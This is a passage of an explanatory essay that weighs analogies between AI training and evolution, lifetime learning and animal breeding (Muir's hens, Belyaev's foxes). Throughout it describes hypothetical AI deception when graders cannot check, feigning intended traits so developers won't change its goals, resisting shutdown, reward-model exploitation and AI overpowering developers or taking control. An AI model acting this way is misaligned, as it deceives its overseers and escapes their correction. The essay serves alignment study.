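Defenders of the argument from evolution also deny that AI training has a fixed target. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against versions of itself. A tactic might earn reward against weak opponents, then stop earning it once opponents learned to counter it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, while a bacterium's situation would be like being rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. But survival plays the same role for the bacterium as winning does for AlphaGo, and the useful tactic changes in both cases. Language models fit Sotala's picture even less well, since developers train them first to predict text and then to satisfy various graders.

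The defenders also answer that the critics' own premise is alarming. If reward never gives a system a goal and only strengthens whatever was active at the time, developers can't install a goal by rewarding it. They have to find out afterwards which goals the updates happened to build. Evolution's lack of a target would then be a reason for more care with AI, unless the strengthened traits usually turn out to be the intended ones.

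### Many goals fit the same history

Some researchers think the discussion improves if we stop asking what a process optimizes for. Training and selection impose conditions of the form "in these situations, behave in these ways", and any goal that meets the conditions can survive. If developers reward a model for true answers to questions whose answers they know, they may get a model that tells the truth, or one that lies when they can't check. The network's built-in biases help determine which they get, as in the mazes with red doors.

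Three kinds of creature might have reproduced about equally well in the ancestral environment: those that wanted many descendants, those that wanted to fill the universe with their DNA, and those that wanted as much sex as possible between fertile partners. With contraception, the third kind can get what it wants without reproducing.

Replacing DNA with another material, as with Soares's silicon children, would be a failure if selection had favoured DNA itself, but a success if it had favoured inherited information in any material.

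Biology rules out some cruder readings, such as the idea that the sheer number of DNA molecules was what counted. An animal could pack extra copies of its genome into every cell with little effort, yet animals generally don't, and human red blood cells even discard their DNA. But until now, every descendant that inherited an animal's traits did so through DNA or a closely related molecule, so we can't tell from the record which of the two readings is correct, and there may be no correct one.

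This supports Sotala's claim that selection had no definite goal for humans to fail. The possibility claim still holds in a better form, which doesn't assume that evolution wanted anything. A selection process can produce an agent whose goals agree with a given standard in every situation so far and disagree with it later. The probability claim gets less support, because the intended goal would fit the same history.

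### When somebody does have an intention

Gradient descent has no more of a goal than natural selection does, but the people who run it have one. If humans replace their DNA, nobody's wishes could settle whether selection succeeded. Developers, however, can say they didn't mean to train a model that lies whenever they can't check, even if every answer it gave in training earned full reward. Byrnes's comparison with an imagined designer who runs evolution on purpose adds someone with a goal to the human case.

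The moth breeder is in the same position as AI developers. Suppose that some moths are pale at any temperature, while others are pale only in the cold. The breeder always inspects them on winter evenings, so both kinds pass. In summer, half the moths turn dark, and the breeder has a legitimate complaint, which the birds never had. Unlike the birds, the breeder can also warm a few moths before choosing.

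A program calculates the reward, so developers can also run it on answers the model has never given and look for scoring mistakes, whereas nobody calculates fitness in advance. Developers can stop training, change the examples and start again. They can also penalize an unwanted trait directly. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait's score from the reward, which would lower the reward for following wrong hints.

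But an intention has no effect on training until someone turns it into examples, tests or penalties. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Belyaev could see these changes, but an AI developer can penalize only traits that someone has thought to measure, and a tendency to lie when nobody can check is by definition hard to measure.

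## Which process in the living world is most like training an AI?

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by a method close to gradient descent. It swims roughly straight while conditions improve, and otherwise tumbles at random until it faces a new direction. One reply in CuriousApe11's online discussion *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) proposed this as the best biological comparison for gradient descent. But we can't use it to learn which goals a trained system will have, because the bacterium isn't learning to want anything. A useful comparison has to involve a process that shapes what a creature pursues.

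Writers on AI have mostly compared training to natural selection, the learning a brain does in one lifetime, or selective breeding. These processes differ in who sets the criterion, what gets adjusted, how much information each step carries, and what the learner already knows when its goals form.

### A genome of 750 megabytes

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on natural selection, but they don't claim that it resembles gradient descent in every way. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point to the size of the human genome, about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of DNA's four chemical letters and holds 2 bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or 17,000 for every bit of genome. Genes therefore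 can't set each connection individually and can only influence how the brain grows and learns.

Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares put the rate at a handful of bits per generation. It is so low because selection acts only through which animals become parents. If one animal in eight becomes a parent, that selection is worth 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Luck reduces the figure further, since accidents such as falling trees kill good hunters as well as bad ones.

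Gradient descent can store far more information than natural selection can. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome, and a training step can change every parameter. Text also carries much more information than a list of survivors. If a model gave the next word a probability of 1/4, seeing that word gives it 2 bits of information. A batch of a million such words carries 2 million bits, although the model won't retain them all.

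The difference shrinks in reinforcement learning. When a program marks an answer right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit of information, however many steps the model took to reach the answer. Developers can collect thousands of marks in the time an animal takes to grow up, but each mark provides about as little information as a single animal's survival or death.

### Does more information mean more control?

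Yudkowsky and Soares think the small genome helped to make people kind. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Genes could achieve this by building people who really cared about their friends, or people who pretended to care when it helped them. Pretending well takes far more knowledge about who will believe what than the genome can hold. People also had to look honest long before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. Real friendship was the simpler solution, and natural selection strongly favours simple solutions. Gradient descent favours them less, because it has room for a huge number of separate patterns. They expect this difference to make AI systems less like us, but they don't expect it to make them better behaved.

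Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that most evolved animals lack anything like human kindness. Lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs. They would not expect evolution to produce human values a second time if it started again from jellyfish, and they think putting AI systems in simulated tribes would be even less likely to produce them. They also don't expect human text to make an AI kind, since a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

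Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, an optimist called Simplicia argues that natural selection provided very little information about which drives an animal should have. It only favoured whichever gene variants left more copies, so the drives that emerged depended on accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which leaves far fewer possibilities for how a model turns out. Simplicia doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English, as language models do. Her opponent, Doomimir, answers that these models seem good to people because training has optimized them to seem that way.

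Both sides could be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI probably wouldn't acquire human kindness as a by-product of training, while the critics explain how developers might deliberately train an AI to have it.

Whether more information gives developers more control depends on which situations they check. Suppose a model answers questions in 1,000 subjects, and its graders can recognize a false answer in only 900 of them. A model with very little room to store information might have to use one policy for every subject. A model with plenty of room could learn to be truthful in the 900 and merely persuasive in the other 100, so the extra room would make deception easier to learn. If the developers found out, they could correct its behaviour in those 100 subjects without spoiling the rest, which natural selection could hardly do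 with a genome.

Simplicia's best answer is that neural networks also favour simple patterns, so a network is unlikely to learn a complicated exception for no reason. That makes arbitrary exceptions less of a worry, but if graders give higher marks to persuasive falsehoods in the 100 subjects, a simple pattern such as "say what graders like" would fit all 1,000 subjects.

### Is evolution the programmer?

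Some researchers think natural selection is the wrong process to compare with training. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that engineers write before they train a system, such as one that learns to play Pac-Man. In this comparison, the learning that a brain does during a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained system. Evolution corresponds, at most, to an automatic search that the engineers might run over a few settings in their code, such as the step size.

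This fits the genome's small capacity. Genes and engineers both provide a learning method and a source of reward, but experience shapes the brain's individual connections and the network's parameters. In the brain, the reward comes from innate drives, such as the pleasure of sweetness and the unpleasantness of pain.

How well the comparison holds depends on how much of their motivation people learn. In CuriousApe11's discussion, Byrnes contrasted this view with that of the psychologist Steven Pinker and of Tooby and Cosmides, who consider learning within a lifetime less important. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the second view, and that this explains some of their disagreements with other researchers. If genes largely determine what adults want, evolution played most of the role that training plays in an AI, whereas if people learn most of what they want, evolution only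 set the conditions for that learning.

The size of the human genome can't settle which process is most like training an AI. Its 750 megabytes are far too little to list a brain's connections, but they could hold the text of about a thousand novels, which is enough for a long and detailed set of drives. How much is innate also varies between animals and between skills. A foal walks within hours of birth, so its genes must have provided much of that skill, but people have to learn to read. Comparing AI training to how people come to read may therefore give a different answer from comparing it to how they come to fear heights or love babies.

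Another reply in the discussion was that the best comparison may change as AI systems do. Future systems might learn how to learn, and gradient descent would then be shaping a learning method, as evolution did. They might also deliberately redesign themselves, which has no good counterpart in evolution or in learning within a lifetime.

### Ev returns after 100,000 years

To keep what is useful in the human example, Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. Fitness is relative, so she can't raise everyone's at once. Instead, she aims for a design in which no individual could raise their own fitness much by behaving a little differently while everyone else stayed the same.

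Ev gives humans a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. She wants them to avoid injury, so she makes injuries painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts sweetness detectors on their tongues and makes the signal rewarding, especially when they are hungry. She tests groups of humans in Africa and adjusts the design until they behave much as fitness requires. Then she leaves and comes back in 2025.

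Sotala might tell her that everything is working. People still like sweet food, and they still eat when they are hungry. Byrnes agrees but thinks Ev would be astonished anyway:

- Some people care intensely about things she could never have predicted in detail, such as the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo.
- People alter parts of her design that they dislike. They take Ozempic to change their appetite, Adderall to change their attention, and hormones to prevent pregnancy.
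- Drives she added for good reasons now lead to ice cream, fentanyl, social media and virtual friends. She made humans curious so that they would explore the land around them, and some now explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house.

In the last group, Byrnes notices that human culture has tended over time to invent things that stimulate innate drives more directly. This can happen even if individuals don't seek as much reward as possible. The trend worries Byrnes because our strongest values also come from innate social drives, which technology can't yet stimulate very effectively without real people. If virtual friends became much better company, they might compete with human friendship and love. An AI with humanlike social instincts could go wrong in the same way.

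Byrnes imagines that Ev also designed wasps and trees, and checked on each after 5,000 generations. When an animal surprised her, the cause was usually something outside it, such as a colder climate or a new competitor. Occasionally, a burrowing animal might slowly change the soil it lived in. Humans have changed their own circumstances far more quickly and thoroughly than any of her other creations, and are still doing so.

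The story removes two weaknesses of the original argument. Ev has an aim, so it makes sense to ask whether humans turned out as she wanted. Like an AI developer, she also designs a reward and a learning method but doesn't set the finished brain's connections herself. However, the storyteller still decides what she wants in unforeseen cases, such as people replacing their DNA.

A larger weakness is that Ev stays away for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers the objection that real developers will have better tools, such as simulated tests, ways to inspect a system's internal workings, and supervision while it runs. Byrnes doubts that testing beforehand could give much confidence about a system that keeps inventing new ideas and options, just as knowing people well today doesn't let anyone predict humanity's distant future. But Byrnes accepts that continuous supervision would make a big difference.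 If Ev had visited every week, she could have corrected the sweetness drive when she saw the first sugar refinery.

Another objection is that Ev should have predicted many of these surprises. Byrnes hopes that developers will do better, but expects some to be careless about which drives they install. He adds that the surprises look more predictable now than they would have 100,000 years ago.

### What went wrong with ice cream?

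Byrnes's mapping also changes which kind of alignment failure a love of ice cream is. If evolution is the training process and fitness is its objective, it is a failure of inner alignment, because people came to want a proxy for fitness. If childhood is the training process, the reward is the pleasant signal from the tongue. A child who eats ice cream gets that signal and wants more, so the child ends up wanting what the training rewarded. This makes it a failure of outer alignment, because the fault is in the reward that evolution supplied.

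The AI researcher Quintin Pope finds this much less alarming. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope points out that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not select against wanting it. Developers, by contrast, can penalize an AI for anything they see it do wrong. They also choose the examples it learns from, whereas evolution set people's drives but did not choose the experiences each person learned from.

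As with Belyaev's foxes, this fix works only for faults that somebody notices. Nothing in the child's brain detects that the reward for eating ice cream was a mistake, and a flawed grading program would likewise reinforce the wrong behaviour in an AI until its developers found the flaw.

Lifetime learning also produces goals that differ from the reward, as people who avoid addictive drugs show. Turner and Pope consider this encouraging because it suggests that learners can come to care about things in the world, not just the signals in their own heads. They argue that researchers should study how people acquire such values, since there are billions of human lives to learn from, while evolution has produced human intelligence only once.

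Billions of human lives are better evidence than one species, but they are not billions of independent tests. Nearly all people have similar innate drives, so their lives are more like many runs of one training program. We can learn from them that this program usually produces adults who love their friends, but not how often a randomly chosen program would. Nobody has yet written down the human program, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect an AI without the relevant drives to turn out differently.

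Developers have more control than parents over what gets rewarded. If a child enjoys humiliating a classmate, the parents can punish the behaviour but can't turn off the pleasure, whereas developers can decide never to reward cruelty. Breeders have similar freedom to choose what they favour, which is why several writers prefer to compare AI training with breeding.

### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many points, compared AI training to selective breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considers natural selection a fairly weak comparison because developers can shape training deliberately. If people were breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, he thinks they would quite likely succeed across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people then carefully continued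 the programme, he thinks it would plausibly work until abilities were very far beyond ours.

The second step matters because it avoids the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky worries about. Christiano sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require such a jump, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He still thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. The breeding argument supports only a "much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's.

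*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a 2026 essay, uses dogs to develop the comparison. Over roughly ten thousand years of living with people, dogs acquired strong hormonal responses to human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were deliberately bred to be aggressive. The essay argues that we should judge dogs by what breeders selected for, not by how well they pursue genetic fitness.

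The essay also argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding. A breeder must wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent changes each parameter in response to each example. A language model can also represent its developers' aims, whereas no dog has a concept of the ideal companion species. The essay therefore likens training to human learning in how precisely it adjusts the learner, and to breeding in that somebody chooses what to reward, two features that natural selection lacks.

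But the essay accepts that a superintelligent dog might be dangerous. Such a dog might love its owner and still build a world full of ideal owners, who would play with dogs more patiently than any human could. It might alter real people to fit that ideal, or get rid of them. Today's dogs can't do any of this, so their friendliness hasn't been tested in this way. The essay's remedy, like Christiano's, is to keep breeding for better aims as intelligence increases.

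### The Siberian foxes

Belyaev began the best-known experiment on breeding for friendliness in Siberia in 1959. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the experiment started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. Experimenters bred only foxes that behaved affectionately towards a person, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. In each generation, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents. Choosing one male in 20 provides about 4.3 bits of information, and choosing one female in five provides about 2.3, so even this intense selection supplied only a few bits per generation.

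Most of the original foxes responded to people with fear, aggression or both. *Human Social Evolution* reports that several generations later, the experiment had produced foxes that sought people out. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol also fell drastically compared with those of foxes outside the programme. This is good evidence that selecting for friendly behaviour can make animals friendly, and that the change involves more than behaviour put on for the experimenter.

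Later accounts dispute how much of the change began with Belyaev. Farmers had already bred his foxes' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years, so the foxes weren't wild. *Being a Dog* traces them to a Canadian farm population that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the rapid response in the first ten generations strongly suggests that the necessary gene variants were there from the start. Belyaev's breeding may have mostly brought together variants that already existed.

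Researchers also disagree about what causes the floppy ears and curled tails. Belyaev's followers explain them as side effects of tameness, but *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) attributes the traits domestic animals share to disrupted reproduction. If the paper is right, the foxes are weaker evidence that selecting for one trait brings a predictable set of unwanted ones.

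The dispute makes the foxes a closer match for language models in one way. Belyaev started with foxes that already had some tendency to be friendly, and AI developers start reinforcement learning with a model that can already imitate kind people. In both cases, a small amount of selection can bring out the existing tendency. But a model that has learned from human text can also imitate cruel people, and the foxes' friendliness doesn't tell us whether that ability would go away.

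When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for less fear of humans, the birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) reports that they were still just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. In general, domestication seems to change how easily a species' basic behaviours are triggered more than it changes the behaviours themselves. An AI developer would therefore want to know whether training had removed a dangerous motive or only made it harder to trigger.

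### Muir's hens

Hens show what can happen when breeders select for the right trait in the wrong conditions. Egg companies had trouble telling which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg, so breeders moved hens into single cages and counted each hen's eggs. On farms, though, hens lived in groups, where they often pecked each other, sometimes to death, and farmers trimmed their beaks to limit the damage.

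In 1982, the geneticist William Muir started a line of White Leghorns that he selected by family. He housed the daughters of one cock together in a cage of nine, without trimming their beaks, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage did. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that yearly deaths in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. In an unselected line kept in single cages, where no hen could attack another, yearly deaths were 9.1%. Egg production in the selected line rose from 91 to 237 a year for each hen that entered the cages, mainly because far more hens survived.

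Muir and a colleague then compared three lines in cages of 12, again with intact beaks: the group-selected line, an unselected control line from the same stock, and the commercial strain, which the company had continued to select for individual egg production in single cages. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the controls and 89% of the commercial hens, according to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014). The commercial strain laid the most eggs when hens lived alone, but the group-selected line laid the most in groups.

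Popular accounts often describe a different experiment. In the introduction to ProSocial World's interview with Muir, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), breeders bred from the most productive hen in each cage of nine. She was the biggest bully and laid more by making her neighbours lay less. Her descendants were so aggressive that they killed each other. Doomimir uses a similar version in *The Standard Analogy*. The story is a good example of a badly chosen reward, because bullying raised a hen's score.

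The published comparison is more worrying for AI developers because bullying became worse while every measured result improved. The commercial hens lived alone during selection, so bullying couldn't raise a hen's score, and nobody could see it. Muir and colleagues explain that some genes increase a hen's own output and also make her a worse neighbour. Selection in single cages favours these genes because they raise her output, but it doesn't measure the harm to her neighbours. The problem appeared only under a distribution shift, when the hens were housed together.

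The hen comparison is imperfect because the commercial strain had a long separate history that may have changed it in other ways. A later experiment on quail kept conditions more equal. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, used the same method in two lines to select birds that were heavier at 43 days. The lines differed only in whether the birds lived in cages of 16 with relatives or with birds from other families. Among relatives, a bird that injured its neighbours lowered the scores of birds that shared many of its genes, so selection worked against this behaviour. Weight in that line rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection, ten times the 0.13 grams in the other line, and mortality was 6.6% instead of 8.5%.

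Animals bred for gentleness can do well among their own kind but be at a disadvantage among others. Muir told ProSocial World about a pig-breeding firm that used similar methods and quickly improved its animals' welfare. New owners dropped the gentle lines because ordinary pigs beat up the gentle ones when farmers mixed the two.

### What nobody selected against

A staff member at MIRI, speaking personally, answered Christiano's argument with the example of tigers. A tiger's bright orange fur seems ill-suited to hunting in a green forest, but deer see orange and green as much the same colour, so selection didn't eliminate it. The staff member expects AI training to leave similarly conspicuous traits wherever the tests don't detect them. Breeding pugs and bulldogs for their faces also gave them unintended breathing problems. Those breeders already knew dogs' bodies and instincts well, whereas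 nobody understands a large neural network to that degree.

The hen example supports this reply, because the breeders missed a trait that mattered enormously. But it also supports Christiano, because Muir largely fixed the problem within a few generations once he selected under realistic conditions. Anyone who predicts that deliberate training will fail has to explain why AI developers would not do what Muir did. Developers might lack a realistic test or have only one chance to run it.

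Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees that an intelligent designer who can check, anticipate and adapt helps, but doubts that AI companies are doing enough of this. Harms imagines a human mind that runs on a computer and has altered itself until it wants only to work as an accountant and accumulate money. Almost no language model has been trained in ways relevant to how it should treat such a being, just as none of our ancestors underwent selection relevant to condoms. Better foresight would help with situations that developers can anticipate, but powerful AI may create many that they can't.

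Harms also thinks language models already have proxies comparable to the human liking for sex, such as being polite, telling people what they want to hear, and ending replies with a question. It would be strange and possibly dangerous to give power to an AI that valued politeness above everything. But these tendencies aren't necessarily final goals, and the list alone doesn't show which of them a model would still pursue if it could choose.

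Breeding is also an imperfect comparison because a capable AI might well understand how its developers were selecting, and so might pretend to have the traits they wanted. A fox couldn't work out why a person in gloves kept putting a hand into its cage, so it couldn't pretend to be tame for the sake of its offspring. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss this problem while answering the claim that competition between AI systems will make them selfish. They argue that AI systems are more like domestic animals, because people still control which ones get copied and developed further. Selection under that control can favour obedience as easily as selection in the wild favours aggression.

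Boudry and Friederich don't equate "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could domesticate an AI for killing. The comparison would also stop applying if AI systems began copying themselves without permission, just as animals go feral when they escape and choose their own mates. In response to the concern that an AI might hide its selfishness from its developers, they argue that it would need to be selfish already, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises.

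That is a fair answer to the claim about competition, but it doesn't remove the danger of deception. Even an AI with an unselfish goal, such as curing a disease, might pretend to agree with its developers so that they wouldn't change the goal. Boudry and Friederich say they don't address arguments of this kind. Christiano accepts a version of them, agreeing that beyond some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training to keep their influence. The breeders in his breeding programme therefore have to remain able enough to tell when the animals are pretending.

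Breeding is most like AI training in who sets the criterion, and lifetime learning is most like it in how training changes the learner. Natural selection is a poor match in both respects, so its one failure to produce creatures that want fitness is weak evidence of how often deliberate training will fail. The hens are better evidence, and they suggest that a mismatch is likely in any conditions the breeder doesn't test. None of these cases tests the severity claim, because no hen or fox was more capable than its breeder.

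| | Natural selection | Lifetime learning | Selective breeding | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Genes, through innate drives | The breeder | The developers |
| What changes | How common gene variants are | Connections in one brain | How common gene variants are | All the parameters of one network |
| Information per step | A few bits per generation | A constant stream from the senses, plus rewards | A few bits per generation | Up to millions of bits per batch of text, but at most one per right-or-wrong mark |
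| What the learner knows as its goals form | Nothing about fitness | Little at birth, more every year | Nothing about the breeder's aims | A great deal about people and their aims, from text |

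## Does human history show that alignment fails when abilities grow quickly?

Humans outgrew the process that produced them, unlike Belyaev's foxes and Muir's hens. People who make the timing claim therefore rely heavily on human history, especially when predicting a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

### From the savanna to the Moon

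People landed on the Moon with brains that had evolved for foraging. Soares points out that this didn't require many generations of selection for better rocket engineers. The intelligence that helped people hunt and make tools also worked for physics. But their desires didn't adapt in the same way, and people who understand genetic fitness still don't pursue it.

Yudkowsky attributes this to a difference between beliefs and goals. If an engineer is wrong about how a fuel burns, "reality hits back" and the rocket explodes on the launch pad, but nothing in physics corrects a wish to bomb a city with the rocket. Yudkowsky also thinks that good reasoning, unlike alignment, has a fairly simple core, so a mind that learns it in a few areas can use it in most others.

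Better reasoning might even undo earlier training. Yudkowsky compares teaching an AI to accept being shut down with teaching it ordinary arithmetic plus one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The better the AI understands arithmetic, the less likely the exception is to survive. The comparison holds only if resisting shutdown follows from good planning almost as surely as 444 follows from addition. As evidence, Yudkowsky says that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. That failure suggests the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that no solution exists.

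Human history is also ambiguous about how sudden the failure was. Global fertility has fallen by about a third since 1990, too fast for selection to respond, but anyone reading the statistics could follow the decline year by year. An AI developer who checked a model every week might have time to correct a change that was far too fast for selection. The human case is therefore a warning about learners that change much faster than anything can correct them, but we can't infer from it whether AI systems will change too fast for their developers to correct.

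Yudkowsky also expects late failures for a reason that doesn't depend on human history. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it expects to succeed, so the first real test of whether it would try is already dangerous. Developers can stage a fake opportunity earlier and train against bad behaviour there, but he expects the resulting fixes to fail in a much more intelligent system.

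### Pope's argument from culture

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Most animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, which selection changes very slowly. Humans also pass on some of what they have learned, so each generation can start from where the last one stopped.

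Pope estimates that if a brain makes two small updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, a person makes about 1.26 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn permanently enters their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are very rough because they don't account for how useful each update is. But they show how steady improvement in brains could lead to a sudden jump in human abilities once learning began to accumulate.

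AI developers have no similar reserve of discarded learning to start using. They use most of their computing power on one large training run, and gradient descent stores the results in the model's parameters. They don't train millions of small models, delete them all and then slightly adjust the design. They do usually start the next model from scratch, but Pope replies that even perfect reuse of earlier training would save little, because each new model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest.

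Pope says that to repeat the jump in human abilities, developers would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which gives other carmakers no evidence about their own cars.

Pope also argues that people today are more like new models trained on different data than like ancestral humans in new surroundings, because each person's brain learns afresh. This is convincing about people who grew up with video games, but less so about women who grew up before the contraceptive pill and started taking it as adults. Pope could answer that their brains were still learning. But the same would be true of an AI that keeps learning while it works, and its developers couldn't treat each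 change as a new training run they had planned.

Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast in other ways, for instance if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human jump, and expects alignment methods to survive it. As evidence, he lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts that none of the advances would badly disrupt any of the methods. For example, giving a model a way to look up documents might change which settings work best for RLHF, but engineers could find new ones. Most of the advances made training more efficient or more stable, so they are weak evidence about how the same methods would fare if a system suddenly became much more capable.

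### Did culture really work that way?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputes Pope's account of other animals. Many species pass on more than genes. The young imitate their parents, inherit their microbes and live in the dams or burrows they built. In some parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. If handing down knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that natural selection produced almost none of the benefit before humans.

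Kulveit suggests that culture was a new form of evolution in which ideas spread and compete. It may have begun when people started passing ideas on faster than they lost them. Suppose 100 people know how to make a tool, and every ten of them teach nine others before they die. After ten generations, only about 35 people know how to make it. If every ten teach eleven instead, about 259 people do. A slight improvement in memory or speech could therefore be enough to make ideas spread instead of dying out. AI might have similar thresholds, and Kulveit argues that nobody understands the jump in human abilities well enough to rule this out.

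One reader answered that imitation is far weaker than speech. A monkey that copies a movement doesn't learn why it works, and growing up behind a good dam doesn't seem to make beavers build better ones. Pope could say instead that other animals barely *improve* on what earlier generations learned. That seems right, but it weakens his claim that AI has already removed the bottleneck. Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that if you explained something new to GPT-4, the model no longer knew it when you opened a new chat. What it had learned was lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

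Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Pope's own exceptions undermine his conclusion. An AI that does AI research resembles people working out how to educate other people, and an AI that produces training data resembles people writing textbooks. If one model could do a human researcher's job, developers could run many copies of it at high speed. In his view, the new process only has to be too fast for the old one to control, not billions of times more powerful. Selection limited the growth of celibate religious communities, for instance, but it worked better on cultures that changed slowly.

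Pope is probably right that we can't predict the size of a future jump in AI abilities from the size of the human jump. But his broader conclusion, that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, holds only if we know what caused the human jump and know that AI lacks that cause. Kulveit gives good reasons to doubt that we know the cause, and Mowshowitz gives good reasons to doubt that we know AI lacks it.

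### Generating, judging and building on ideas

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is very unlike AI training, but thinks Pope describes only part of how humans progress. Pope discusses how people generate ideas and pass them on. People also judge which ideas make sense, and then build on the ones that do. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them any new data.

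Byrnes calls the ability to tell whether an idea is coherent "discernment". It improves with practice, even without outside confirmation that the judgement was right. Pope expects the need for new experimental data to limit how fast AI systems could teach themselves. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of data, because they are better at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

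An agent that can generate, judge and accumulate ideas keeps gaining options that didn't exist when its goals formed. This is how humans came to surprise Ev, the imaginary designer. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and Byrnes expects even stranger changes over the next 100,000. So he doesn't think the jump in human abilities was a single event that ended when culture began.

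A commenter was more hopeful because AI seems to improve gradually. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the methods that kept one safe will probably work on the next. Byrnes replied that this describes improvements that people make by supplying bigger models and better data, whereas early humans improved enormously without anyone giving them bigger brains. He expected AI to make a similar transition over perhaps a couple of years, rather than in a single training run, but feared that developers would waste that time.

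Byrnes's version of the timing claim doesn't depend on exactly how culture began. By itself, though, it implies only that an AI's goals will face repeated new tests, not that they will fail those tests. For example, someone who moves from a village to a large city has many new opportunities to steal but may never take one.

### Do values carry over better than abilities?

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that an AI's values should hold up better in new situations than its abilities do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. In RLHF, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, is often a small addition to a large language model. An AI that is unsure whether something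 is good can also assume it is bad and avoid it, but caution won't help it build a bridge if it doesn't know how.

People can also have preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, firmly opposes making a super-plague, though he has no idea how to make one. If an AI learned such preferences from people, those preferences could still guide it when it became far more capable than people.

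These examples are mostly about judging outcomes, while people supervising an AI often have to judge plans. A patient knows that recovery would be good but may not know which of two new drugs will lead to it. Yudkowsky argues that people won't be able to work out the consequences of plans that depend on facts only the AI knows. Checking a proof is easy because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, but nobody has a comparable test for a plan to reorganize a country's hospitals.

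Greater ability can also expose flaws in a reward model that seemed reliable. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible answers is harmful but looks better to the reward model than any good answer. A system that considers ten answers and gives the one with the highest score will give a harmful answer about 1% of the time. If it considers 1,000, the figure is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. A more thorough search is more likely to find the mistakes in the same reward model. Millidge acknowledges this danger, particularly when the system being trained is much more capable than the reward model.

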